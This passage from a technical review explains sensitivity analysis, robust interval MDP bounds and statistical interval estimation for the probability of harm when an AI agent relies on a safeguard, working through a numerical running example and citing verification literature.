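This rule does not account for how much data each component already has. In the running example, if all tests cost the same, following it would mean observing about 11 steps for each staged hazard. But with the data collected so far, one more staged hazard would reduce the variance of the result as much as about 900 more observed steps.

When a model is too large to write down as a matrix, Gall and colleagues estimate derivatives from simulated runs. At every transition, the program adds the derivative of the logarithm of that transition's probability to a running total. At the end of the run, it multiplies the total by the outcome, which is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. The average of these products over many runs is an unbiased estimate of the derivative. On artificial chains, 100,000 runs gave estimates about 5% off the exact answer, and the time needed depended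 on the length of a run rather than the number of states.

Rare harms make this method less efficient. In the running example, only one simulated deployment in a thousand ends in harm, and the others contribute nothing to the estimate. With 100,000 runs, the developer would have about 100 harmful ones, so an error of 10% or more would be normal.

### When a derivative misleads

A derivative is accurate for small changes in a parameter, but the parameter's plausible range may be wide. If *d* is 0.001 instead of 0.01, linear extrapolation from the derivative gives a probability of harm of 0.19%, but the true figure is 0.99%. Elasticity is more accurate here because the probability of harm is almost inversely proportional to *d*. An elasticity of −1 correctly implies that a tenfold fall in *d* means about ten times the risk.

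Derivatives can also change abruptly when an agent has a choice. If the agent can ask the human reviewer instead of relying on the safeguard, the derivative of the lowest achievable probability of harm with respect to *q* is about 0.1 at *q* = 0.01 but zero at *q* = 0.03.

Inputs can also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. A common shortcut misses this by moving each input to the end of its range while holding the others at their estimates. Raising *p* to 0.0015 increases the probability of harm from 0.10% to 0.15%, and raising *q* to 0.03 increases it from 0.10% to 0.30%. Adding both increases to the original 0.10% gives a worst case of 0.35%, but making both changes at once gives 0.45%. A developer who relied on the sum would wrongly conclude that the deployment meets a limit of 0.4%.

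*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third ranked inputs by changing them one at a time. This method is sound for a linear model, but fewer than one in ten of the papers clearly used one. The method also gets worse as inputs are added, because it never combines extreme values of different inputs. With ten inputs, it leaves more than 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored.

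### Global measures

Global sensitivity measures let all the inputs vary at once over their whole ranges. Unlike derivatives, they usually need a probability distribution for the inputs. Risk analysts have begun to do this kind of analysis for AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks down how much each risk factor contributes to the uncertainty.

The best-known global measures are the Sobol' indices, which divide up the variance of the output. The first-order index of an input is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned that input's true value:

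$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[w \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)}$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the input and E[*w* | *x*ᵢ] is the average output when that input is fixed. The total index also includes every interaction that involves the input. It equals the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every other input. An input with a first-order index near zero may still matter through interactions, so only a total index near zero justifies fixing the input at its estimate.

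Suppose the developer keeps *d* at 0.01 and describes *p* and *q* by independent lognormal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. Their means are the estimates, and their standard deviations are the standard errors given above. On their own, *q* accounts for 83% of the variance and *p* for 8%, and their interaction accounts for another 8%. The total indices are 92% for *q* and 17% for *p*, which add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

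Shapley effects avoid this double counting. They come from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings fairly among its players. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one by one, records how much variance each removes, and averages each input's reductions over every possible order. Learning *q* first removes 83% of the variance, and learning it after *p* removes 92%, so its Shapley effect is the average, 87.5%. The effect of *p* is 12.5%, and the two add up to 100%.

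Shapley effects also work when inputs are correlated, as *p* and *q* would be if harder tasks caused both more hazards and more misses. Sobol' indices no longer divide the variance into separate shares in that case. But *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) warns that Shapley effects do not separate interactions in the model from correlations between the inputs. The developer might need to know which is present, because if *p* and *q* are correlated, the developer would need data on how they vary together.

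All these measures use variance to summarize uncertainty, which may not suit someone who mainly wants to know whether the probability of harm could be far above its estimate. Borgonovo's delta uses the whole distribution of the output instead. The analyst compares the output's probability density with its density when one input is fixed, takes half the area between the two curves, and averages over the possible values of that input. The result is 0 if the output does not depend on the input, and it is never more than 1.

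Delta also stays the same if the analyst reports the logarithm of the output, as is common for very small probabilities, but Sobol' indices change. In the example, taking the logarithm turns the product of *p* and *q* into a sum, so the interaction disappears and the first-order indices become 88% for *q* and 12% for *p*.

The choice of measure can change the ranking of the inputs as well as their shares. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, applied several measures to a ten-input model of metal strength. Input 6 ranked first on all of them, and inputs 4 and 8 never mattered. Input 3 ranked second and input 7 third on the Sobol' indices, but they switched places on delta.

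Global measures can require very many model runs. Francom and Nachtsheim used two million runs to get reliable Sobol' indices, then got nearly the same values from an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model that they fitted to 1,000 runs. For slower models, they describe the Morris method, which measures the effect of changing one input at a time from many starting points. With 44 runs, it identified the same three important inputs.

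The choice of distribution matters as much as the choice of measure. The table compares the lognormal distributions with flat ones, which make every value in the previous section's region equally likely (*p* from 0.0005 to 0.0015 and *q* from 0.01 to 0.03).

| Share of variance | *p*, lognormal | *q*, lognormal | *p*, flat | *q*, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol' index | 8% | 83% | 48% | 48% |
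| Total Sobol' index | 17% | 92% | 52% | 52% |
| Shapley effect | 12.5% | 87.5% | 50% | 50% |

With the flat distributions, *p* and *q* rank equally, because each range extends 50% above and below its midpoint. The model is the same in both cases. The flat range for *q* excludes miss rates below 1% or above 3%, but one miss in 100 staged hazards is not enough evidence to rule them out.

A developer who sets too narrow a range for *q* therefore understates both the safeguard's importance and the uncertainty in the overall risk. Saltelli and colleagues note that analysts may be tempted to adjust their input ranges until the output looks acceptable, and they recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated the ranges.

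## Computing worst-case and best-case bounds over a set of environments

The lognormal and flat distributions both assign a likelihood to every value of *q*. A developer may have no basis for those likelihoods but still be able to name a range that contains the true value. The analyst can then compute the highest and lowest probability of harm over the set of environments within the ranges. These bounds are correct whenever the true environment is in the set.

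Suppose the developer's ranges are 0.0004 to 0.002 for *p* and 0.0002 to 0.06 for *q*. Such wide ranges are reasonable with only 10 hazards and 1 miss on record. The calculations here take them as given, because deriving ranges from data is a separate problem.

### Nature as an opponent

An interval MDP has a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability instead of a single value. It is a special case of a robust MDP, where the set of allowed transition probabilities, called the uncertainty set, can have any shape. In an interval MDP, this set contains every choice of probabilities that stays within the bounds and adds up to one for each state and action.

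Suilen and colleagues describe the analysis of these models as a game in which the agent picks an action, and then an opponent called nature picks the transition probabilities from the uncertainty set. In the worst case, nature picks the probabilities that make harm most likely, and in the best case, the ones that make it least likely. Nature represents a search for extreme values, so the analyst does not have to assume that the real environment is hostile.

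The model still assigns probabilities to random events. In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) plan a drone's flight in uncertain wind, knowing only that its mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. They can get probabilities for the wind from weather data but have none for the mass, so they build an interval MDP with intervals wide enough to cover every mass in the range. They then look for the policy with the highest guaranteed probability of reaching the goal safely. The guarantee holds for any mass in the range, with a stated confidence because they estimate the wind's effect from samples.

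### Robust value iteration

Ordinary value iteration starts with a guess at the probability of harm from each state. In each round, it replaces the guess for a state with the average of the guesses for the possible next states, weighted by the transition probabilities. Robust value iteration adds a step in which nature first chooses those probabilities. If the agent wants to avoid harm and nature wants to cause it, the update is

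$$V_{n+1}(s) = \min_{a}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V_n(s')$$

where *V*ₙ(*s*) is the guess for state *s* after *n* rounds and 𝒫(*s*,*a*) is the set of probabilities that nature may use when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. If the agent's policy is fixed, the minimum over actions disappears. For the best case, the analyst replaces the maximum with a minimum.

The inner maximum could be a hard optimisation problem, but for intervals a simple sorting procedure solves it:

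1. Sort the possible next states by their current guesses, with the most harmful first.
2. Give every next state its lower bound. The probability left over is the budget.
3. Go down the list, raising each state to its upper bound until the budget runs out. The last state to be raised may get only part of the way.

In the running example with *d* between 0.005 and 0.02, the probability of staying in Working is 1 − *p* − *d*, so it lies between 0.978 and 0.9946. The computation starts with a guess of 1 for Harm and 0 for every other state. After two rounds, the guess is 0.06 for Hazard and 0.00012 for Working. In the third round, the lower bounds for the transitions out of Working add up to 0.9834, which leaves a budget of 0.0166.

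| Next state | Current guess | Lower bound | Upper bound | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0.06 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Working | 0.00012 | 0.978 | 0.9946 | 0.993 |
| Safe end | 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

Hazard gets 0.0016 of the budget, which raises it to its upper bound. Working gets the remaining 0.015, and Safe end stays at its lower bound. The new guess for Working is 0.002 × 0.06 + 0.993 × 0.00012, or about 0.00024. Reversing the sort order gives nature's choice for the best case: 0.02 for Safe end, 0.9796 for Working and 0.0004 for Hazard.

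The guesses rise slowly towards the true worst case of 2.3%, because a deployment can last hundreds of steps. Getting within 1% of the answer takes about 900 rounds. An analyst who stops early understates the worst case, which makes the system look safer than it is. If the guesses instead start at 1 for every state except Safe end, they fall towards the answer. After 900 rounds they are still at 3.3%, so an analyst who stopped both runs there could be sure only that the worst case is between 2.3% and 3.3%.

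Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, calculate upper and lower values together and stop when the two meet. In some models the upper values never come down to the lower ones, so they shrink the upper values slightly in each round, which loses a little precision. They also give an exact method that alternates between finding the agent's best policy against nature's current choices and updating those choices. On a model with 1,600 states, this method settled after about five rounds.

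### Bounds for the running example

The probability of harm, *pq*/(*d* + *pq*), rises with *p* and *q* and falls with *d*, so its extremes are at the ends of the ranges. Evaluating the formula there gives the same bounds as the iteration.

| Value of *d* | Lowest probability of harm | Highest probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0008% | 1.2% |
| 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.0004% | 2.3% |

With *d* fixed, the highest value is almost 1,500 times the lowest. The range for *q* contributes a factor of 300 and the range for *p* a factor of 5. The original estimate of 0.1% is within the bounds, but the upper bound is 12 times as high.

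Whether the bounds are useful depends on the limit the developer has to meet. With *d* at 0.01, every environment in the set meets a limit of 2%. The limit of 0.25% from the earlier example falls between the bounds, so some environments meet it and others do not. If even the lower bound had been above the limit, the developer would know without collecting more data that the deployment was unacceptable.

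The bounds can also change which policy looks best. At the developer's estimates, relying on the safeguard was better than asking the human reviewer, with a 0.1% probability of harm against 0.2%. But with *d* at 0.01, the worst-case probability is 1.2% for the safeguard and 0.4% for the reviewer. A robust policy, which minimises the worst case, would therefore always ask the reviewer, even though this doubles the risk at the estimated values.

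### Rectangularity

Robust value iteration updates each state separately. This works only if the parameter values in one state don't restrict the values possible in another, an assumption called rectangularity. The name comes from the simplest case, where two numbers that vary independently within their ranges fill a rectangle. The running example meets the assumption because *p* and *d* appear only in Working and *q* appears only in Hazard.

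Suppose a filter passes any message with an unknown probability *p* between 0.1 and 0.9. Harm occurs if the filter passes a misleading message and then blocks the correction that follows. The probability of harm is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 0.25. An interval model has one interval for the probability of passing the first message and another for the probability of blocking the second, both from 0.1 to 0.9. Both probabilities can be 0.9 in this model, so the computed worst case is 0.81, even though no filter can pass 90% of messages and also block 90% of them. The computed best case is also wrong, at 0.01 instead of 0.09.

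The computed worst case is never too low and the computed best case is never too high, so any error is on the safe side. The same is true of parameter lifting, whose bounds are loose for the same reason.

Suilen and colleagues distinguish two degrees of rectangularity. In an (*s*,*a*)-rectangular set, the transition probabilities for each action in each state can vary independently, as in an interval MDP. In an *s*-rectangular set, actions in the same state may share unknowns, but different states may not. For example, the same hazards might be difficult for both the safeguard and the human reviewer to detect, so a high miss rate for one implies a high miss rate for the other.

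With an *s*-rectangular set, the agent's worst-case expected reward can depend on whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing the unknown parameters. Suilen and colleagues give an example in which one unknown, between 0.1 and 0.9, affects two actions in opposite ways. Nature can hold the agent's expected reward down to 55 if it sees the action first. Otherwise, its best choice is 0.5, which gives the agent 75. Agents facing this kind of uncertainty may need to choose actions at random so that nature cannot prepare for a particular one.

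### Can the environment change during a run?

Under static uncertainty, the transition probabilities are set once, before the run begins. Under dynamic uncertainty, they can change every time the system returns to a state. In the running example, a static *q* is a fixed but unknown miss rate. A dynamic *q* could be 6% for one hazard and 0.02% for the next, perhaps because attackers change their methods.

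For (*s*,*a*)-rectangular sets, the distinction often makes no difference. Suilen and colleagues restate Iyengar's lemma that the two worst cases are equal if the agent and nature both use stationary policies, meaning that their choices depend only on the current state. In the running example, the most harmful choice is always the highest *p* and *q* and the lowest *d*. Changing that choice would not raise the upper bound, so it is 2.3% under either interpretation.

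The condition can fail when the number of steps is limited, because the best choice may then depend on how many steps remain. The dynamic worst case is still a valid upper bound for a static environment, but it may be too high.

The difference is larger when an agent can learn about its environment. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) gives an example with two actions and two possible environments. In one environment the first action leads to a good state and the second to a bad state, and in the other the effects are reversed. The best stationary policy chooses at random and reaches the good state half the time. A policy with memory can choose at random once, see what happens, and reach the good state every time after that. This works only if the environment is static, because memory would be useless if nature could swap the effects after each round.

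The right assumption depends on the deployment. If the filter in the earlier example can change between messages, the 0.81 is a possible outcome rather than an artefact of the method.

### How hard the bounds are to compute

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) worked out how the shape of the uncertainty set affects how hard the problem is to solve. They assumed static uncertainty and discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive. The table gives their results as Suilen and colleagues summarise them. A set is convex if every mixture of two members is also a member. "NP-hard" means that no known algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time on every model.

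| Uncertainty set | Kind of policy that is enough for the best worst case | Finding a policy's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, (*s*,*a*)-rectangular | Stationary, no randomness | Polynomial |
| Convex, *s*-rectangular | Stationary, random | Polynomial |
| Convex, not rectangular | Uses history, random | NP-hard |
| Not convex, (*s*,*a*)-rectangular | Stationary, no randomness | NP-hard |
| Not convex, *s*-rectangular or not rectangular | Uses history, random | NP-hard |

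Interval MDPs are popular mainly because they belong in the first row. The worst case is then what Grand-Clément calls an adversarial MDP, in which nature is the decision-maker and its "actions" are the allowed transition probabilities. This is an ordinary planning problem, so standard methods solve it.

Without rectangularity, computing the worst case can be hard even if the agent has no choices. Grand-Clément explains this with a network of states in which the agent earns a reward only in the starting state. The worst case keeps the system away from that state for as long as possible, but the probabilities of moving into each state must add up to one. Under that rule, the worst possible case is a tour that visits every state once before returning. Finding the worst case therefore reveals whether the network has such a tour, which is an NP-hard problem. The rule about incoming probabilities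 connects the states, so the worst case cannot be computed one state at a time. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) studies long-run average rewards and notes that equations like the one behind value iteration typically fail without rectangularity.

Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, considers uncertainty sets described by linear inequalities, which include intervals. For (*s*,*a*)-rectangular sets, evaluating a policy exactly takes polynomial time, and deciding whether any policy meets a given target is in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for the decision problem would also solve parity games, a class of infinite games on graphs, and whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question. If the discount factor is fixed,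 however, a robust version of policy iteration runs in polynomial time. For *s*-rectangular sets, Pérez proves only that the decision problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

### Requirements about order and repetition

Some safety requirements are more complicated than never reaching Harm. A developer might require that a person eventually reads every incident report, or that the agent never deletes a file before backing it up. Analysts write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about "always", "eventually" and "until". Software translates the formula into an automaton, a state machine that tracks whether a run satisfies the requirement. Combining the automaton with the environment model turns the requirement into a condition on which states the combined system visits.

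Bahmani and colleagues show that how hard this analysis is for interval MDPs depends on whether any interval includes zero. They call a model stable if every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero, so nature can change how likely a possible transition is but cannot remove it. This is the graph-preserving condition from parametric models, applied to intervals.

For the requirement about incident reports, suppose the chance that a person reads a waiting report at each step is between 0.01 and 0.5. Even at 0.01, someone will eventually read it with probability 1. If the interval is 0 to 0.5 instead, the chance can be 0 at every step, so the guaranteed probability that someone eventually reads the report falls from 1 to 0.

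In a stable model, every environment in the set has the same possible transitions, so the requirements the agent can satisfy with certainty are the same as in an ordinary MDP. The rest of the analysis reduces to computing a reachability probability, with nature as the opponent. The automaton may also be a simpler kind that guesses about the future, as long as the guessing does not distort probabilities in ordinary MDPs.

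Once intervals can include zero, nature can remove transitions in response to what has happened, and the problem becomes a full game. The automaton must then resolve each guess using only the past, or make no guesses. The usual method for MDPs, which finds the states where success is certain and maximises the chance of reaching one, can also give the wrong answer. Bahmani and colleagues construct a small model in which this method gives a success probability of 1/3, although the agent can guarantee 2/3 by repeatedly choosing an action that nature can undo. Nature loses if it undoes the action forever, so it must eventually let the agent proceed.

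Deciding which states of a general interval MDP guarantee success or failure for an LTL formula is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow doubly exponentially. If the model is stable and the automaton is of the simpler kind, the time is polynomial in the size of both. Bahmani and colleagues analysed stable models of a drone, with up to 2,430 states and 14.9 million transitions, and of a spacecraft, with up to 7,200 states.

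They note that models learned from data are naturally stable, because every observed transition gets a positive probability. This is less reassuring for rare harms, because a transition that nobody has observed is missing from the model, and a sound interval for its probability would start at zero. If the safeguard had caught all 100 staged hazards, for example, the developer could rule out neither a miss rate of zero nor one of 1%.

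### Are worst-case bounds too pessimistic?

A common objection to worst-case bounds is that they describe environments nobody expects to meet. This can happen because the analysis combines values that cannot occur together, as in the filter example. It can also happen because the analysis combines values that are possible but individually unlikely. In the running example, the 1.2% figure requires both *p* and *q* to be at the top of their ranges.

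Requiring a shared parameter to take the same value everywhere it appears rules out impossible combinations. In the filter example, splitting the range of *p* into equal pieces, as in parameter lifting, lowers the bound from 0.81 to 0.45 with two pieces, 0.35 with four and 0.30 with eight. The true maximum is 0.25.

*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) compares how hard it is, with independent and with shared parameters, to decide whether a reachability requirement holds for every policy and every allowed environment. If each transition probability can vary independently by a small amount, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. With a fixed number of shared parameters, it is in both NP and co-NP, so a computer can quickly check a proof of either answer. With an unlimited number of shared parameters, the best upper bound the paper gives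 is the class of problems that ask whether a statement holds for all real numbers, which are as hard as those in the existential theory of the reals (ETR).

Factored models avoid some impossible combinations with less computation. They describe a state by several components, such as the condition of each machine in a network, and give each component its own transition probabilities. The probability of a joint outcome is the product of the components' probabilities. Suppose two reviewers independently approve a request, the first with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. The chance that exactly one approves is at most 0.58. If the analyst instead multiplies the bounds to get a separate interval for each of the four joint outcomes, the calculated maximum rises to 0.70.

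In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) point out that PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models, multiplies intervals in this way. They instead use McCormick envelopes, which are linear inequalities that hold for every true product of two numbers within given ranges. For example, if *x* is at least *a* and *y* is at least *b*, then (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*) cannot be negative, so *xy* is at least *bx* + *ay* − *ab*, which is linear in *x* and *y*. Adding such limits to the inner problem rules out many of the impossible combinations, and standard software can still solve the problem quickly.

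On seven test models, multiplying intervals gave bounds that were 8% to 36% worse than the exact worst case. McCormick envelopes matched the exact result in all seven. In a model of aircraft collision avoidance with 11,153 states, the exact calculation took 42 minutes, the envelopes 44 seconds and the multiplied intervals 6 seconds. The benefit depends on the components being independent. If a common cause made both reviewers more lenient, a factored model would leave out environments that could occur, and its bound could be too low.

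None of this tightens the interval bounds in the running example, which are already exact. To lower the 1.2% worst case, the developer needs evidence that excludes some of the environments. Suppose incident records showed that a hazard gets past the safeguard in at most one step in 20,000. Then *pq* would be at most 0.00005, and the worst case would fall to 0.5% with *d* at 0.01, even though the separate ranges for *p* and *q* stay the same. The set would no longer be rectangular, because a high *p* would rule out a high *q*. Robust value iteration could not use this evidence directly, but the developer could still compute the worst case from the formula.

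Analysts can also replace intervals with *L*₁ balls, which limit the total error in a state's transition probabilities. The worst case then shifts at most a fixed amount of probability from the least harmful outcomes to the most harmful one. *L*₁ balls do not always give tighter bounds than intervals in practice. When Schnitzer and colleagues learned factored models from samples, intervals with McCormick envelopes consistently gave better guarantees. Relaxing (*s*,*a*)-rectangularity to *s*-rectangularity gives less pessimistic results, as Pérez notes, but makes the computation harder.

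How much pessimism is acceptable depends partly on what happens when the bound exceeds the limit. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes software that checks each action before an AI agent takes it. The software computes an upper bound on the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state, and blocks the action if the bound exceeds a limit. A loose bound would therefore stop the agent from doing harmless work, and a bound that was too low could allow a leak of private data.

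There is little evidence on how loose the bounds would be for models of a whole task. In their review, Dantas and colleagues found no study that applied PRISM-style probabilistic model checking to the plans of LLM agents, although they consider it feasible to learn a Markov chain from an agent's records and check it this way.

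## Estimating parameter ranges from data

The worst-case bounds used ranges of 0.0004 to 0.002 for the hazard rate *p* and 0.0002 to 0.06 for the safeguard's miss rate *q*, without deriving them. Both ranges come from the developer's counts of 10 hazards in 10,000 steps and 1 miss in 100 staged hazards. A confidence interval turns such a count into a range. If the experiment were repeated many times and a 95% confidence interval computed each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, whatever that rate is.

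### From counts to intervals

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest interval. After *n* independent trials, the observed frequency differs from the true rate by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this probability to 5% and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

For 10,000 steps, ε is about 0.014. The developer could say only that the hazard rate is 0.001 give or take 0.014, a range too wide to be useful. The margin is this wide because it depends only on the number of trials and must be valid for every possible rate, including one half, where observed frequencies vary most. Reducing the margin to 0.001 would take about 1.8 million steps.

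The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, also uses the number of events. Its upper end is the rate at which so few events would have only a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which so many would have only a 2.5% chance. If the safeguard missed 5.4% of hazards, for example, 100 staged hazards would show one miss or none only about 2.5% of the time. For *x* events in *n* trials at confidence 1 − δ, the interval is

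$$\left[\,B\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2};\,x,\,n-x+1\right),\ B\!\left(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2};\,x+1,\,n-x\right)\right]$$

where *B*(α; *u*, *v*) is the value that a random number from the Beta(*u*, *v*) distribution falls below with probability α.

| Parameter | Evidence | 95% interval from Hoeffding | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 10 hazards in 10,000 steps | 0 to 0.015 | 0.0005 to 0.0018 |
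| *q* | 1 miss in 100 staged hazards | 0 to 0.15 | 0.0003 to 0.054 |

The worst-case bounds use the exact intervals, rounded outward. Each interval misses the true value at most 5% of the time, so both contain their true values at least 90% of the time. With *d* at 0.01, the developer can therefore be at least 90% confident that the probability of harm is between 0.0008% and 1.2%. The upper limit depends only on the upper ends of the intervals. Each upper end is too low at most 2.5% of the time, so the developer can claim the 1.2% limit alone with at least 95% confidence.

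Both kinds of interval assume that the trials are independent and have the same rate. If the 10 hazards came in two bursts during two unusual deployments, they are closer to two independent events than to ten, and the interval for *p* is too narrow.

### A guarantee for the whole model

The same method works for a model with many unknown probabilities. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, describe the standard procedure:

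1. For each state and action, count how often the system moved to each next state.
2. Choose an overall error probability δ, and divide it by the number of unknown transition probabilities.
3. Compute an exact interval for each transition at that stricter level. If nobody has tried an action in some state, its intervals run from 0 to 1.
4. Analyse the resulting interval MDP for the worst case.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its true value, so the true environment is in the set and the worst-case bound is correct. This is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, which means it holds up to a stated error with a stated confidence, given random samples. The intervals need not be independent, because the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances of being wrong.

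Because the unknown probabilities share one allowance for error, their intervals widen as the model grows. One miss in 100 gives *q* an upper end of 5.4% when its interval is computed alone at 95% confidence. If *q* is one of 1,000 unknown probabilities sharing the same 5% error, its upper end rises to 12.5%. The guarantee also holds only if the amount of data is chosen in advance. A developer who keeps testing until the bound meets the limit will be wrong more often than δ implies.

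A correct interval may still be too wide to show whether a system meets a requirement. Alasmari and colleagues give the example of a web server that must handle at least 92% of requests successfully, but whose success rate has a 99% interval of 76% to 98%.

### Sharing data between transitions

Parameter tying can narrow the intervals without more data by pooling the counts of transitions that have the same formula. Suppose one safeguard covers both email and files, and the developer staged 50 hazards of each kind. The safeguard missed one email hazard and no file hazards. Separate 95% intervals have upper limits on the miss rate of 11% for email and 7% for files. Pooling the counts lowers the limit to 5.4% for both. Tying also leaves fewer intervals to split the overall error probability between, so each gets a larger share and can be narrower.

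Tying works only if the formulas are identical. Schnitzer and colleagues extend the idea to different formulas that share parameters. In their example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the chance that a command arrives is a weighted sum of the two channels' reliabilities, with known weights and unknown reliabilities. The interval learned at each position restricts the reliabilities, and they must satisfy all these restrictions at once. If the data put one channel's reliability between 0.8 and 0.9 and the other's between 0.6 and 0.7, then at a position that weights them equally, the chance must be between 0.7 and 0.8, even if the rover has never been there.

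The resulting uncertainty set is not rectangular, so its exact worst case is hard to compute. The most practical of their approximations finds the lowest and highest values each formula can take under all the restrictions, and uses these as the intervals of an ordinary interval MDP. They tested it on six kinds of simulated model, using 100,000 random runs of each and 99.9% confidence. The table shows how tightly each method bounded the best policy's performance from the same runs.

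| Model | States | Parameters | Bounds with tying only | Bounds with shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (probability of success) | 5,463 | 6 | 0.67 to 0.81 | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| Mars rover (probability of success) | 191,868 | 6 | 0 to 0.80 | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| Betting game (expected reward) | 13,500 | 2 | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 |

With tying alone, 100,000 runs were not enough to guarantee the rover any chance of success. Using the shared parameters as well guaranteed a chance of nearly 49% and took 23 more seconds of computing. On a betting model with 185,209 distinct formulas, the method had not finished after two hours.

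Sometimes no parameter values satisfy all the restrictions. If the model is right, this happens with probability at most δ, so Schnitzer and colleagues treat it as evidence against the model. For example, if the safeguard missed 1 of 50 hazards in email and 20 of 50 in files, the two 95% intervals would not overlap, and the developer should doubt that a single *q* applies to both. Pooling the counts first would give an estimate of 21% and hide this difference.

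Factored models, which describe a state by several components, also reduce the amount of data needed. An analyst who learns each component's transition probabilities separately has far fewer numbers to estimate, and every run provides data about every component, whatever the others are doing. In earlier work on these models, Schnitzer and colleagues measured the reduction on a simulated aircraft that has to avoid collisions, using 99.99% confidence and repeating each experiment ten times. Learning the model without components took a million runs to reach a certain performance guarantee. Factored learning reached the same guarantee with 300,000 runs using *L*₁ balls, 100,000 using multiplied intervals, and 60,000 using McCormick envelopes.

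Even 60,000 runs is far more than the roughly 100 deployments in the running example. In these simulations, the researchers also know which parameters or components are shared. An AI developer would have to assume which ones are shared, and a wrong assumption could make the intervals too narrow.

Multiplying estimated rates similarly requires assuming that the events are independent. If two detectors each miss 5% of privacy leaks, 0.25% of leaks get past both when their errors are independent, but 5% do when they miss the same leaks. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* avoids the assumption by computing an upper bound that holds for any correlation between the detectors.

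### When the harm has never happened

Observing zero events in *n* trials also limits how high the true rate *r* can plausibly be. The chance of seeing no events is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is approximately 3/*n* and is known as the rule of three. It is the zero-event case of the exact interval, with the whole 5% error at the upper end because the lower end is zero.

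If the safeguard had caught all 100 staged hazards, the rule would still allow a miss rate of up to 3%. Showing that *q* is at most 1% takes about 300 hazards without a miss. The developer could also apply the rule directly to deployments, without a model. If none of the 100 observed deployments ended in harm, the probability of harm is at most 3% with 95% confidence. Staging hazards and multiplying rates in the model gives an upper limit of 1.2% at the same confidence, which is lower by a factor of only 2.5.

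A developer would need to observe about 3,000 deployments without harm to show directly that the probability of harm is at most 0.1%, and three million to show that it is at most one in a million. If one harm occurred, the required number would rise by almost 60%, even if the developer had planned for that possibility.

### Starting from what an assessor will assert

An assessor usually has evidence besides test counts, such as the quality of the system's design or its record elsewhere. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the results. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates, and few assessors can justify that much detail.

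Conservative Bayesian inference asks for only a few statements. It considers every prior that agrees with them and uses the least favourable one, meaning the one that gives the least support to the safety claim. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the basic case. Before testing, an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most some ambitious goal ε. The claim to support is that it is at most a less demanding limit *b*. If no failures occur, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε, the highest rate the assessor's statement allows there, and the rest just above *b*, where a bad system is hardest to detect. After *n* tests without failure, confidence in the claim is at least

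$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

For the safeguard, suppose the assessor is 75% confident before testing that *q* is at most 0.001 and wants to claim that it is at most 0.01. After 100 staged hazards without a miss, confidence in the claim is at least 88%, and after 300 it is at least 98%.

Such results can require much more evidence than ordinary Bayesian ones. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers a claim that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly with 99% probability. Under a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, the probability of *m* more successes after *k* successes and no failures is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + *m* + 1). The claim then needs 4,602 demands without failure.

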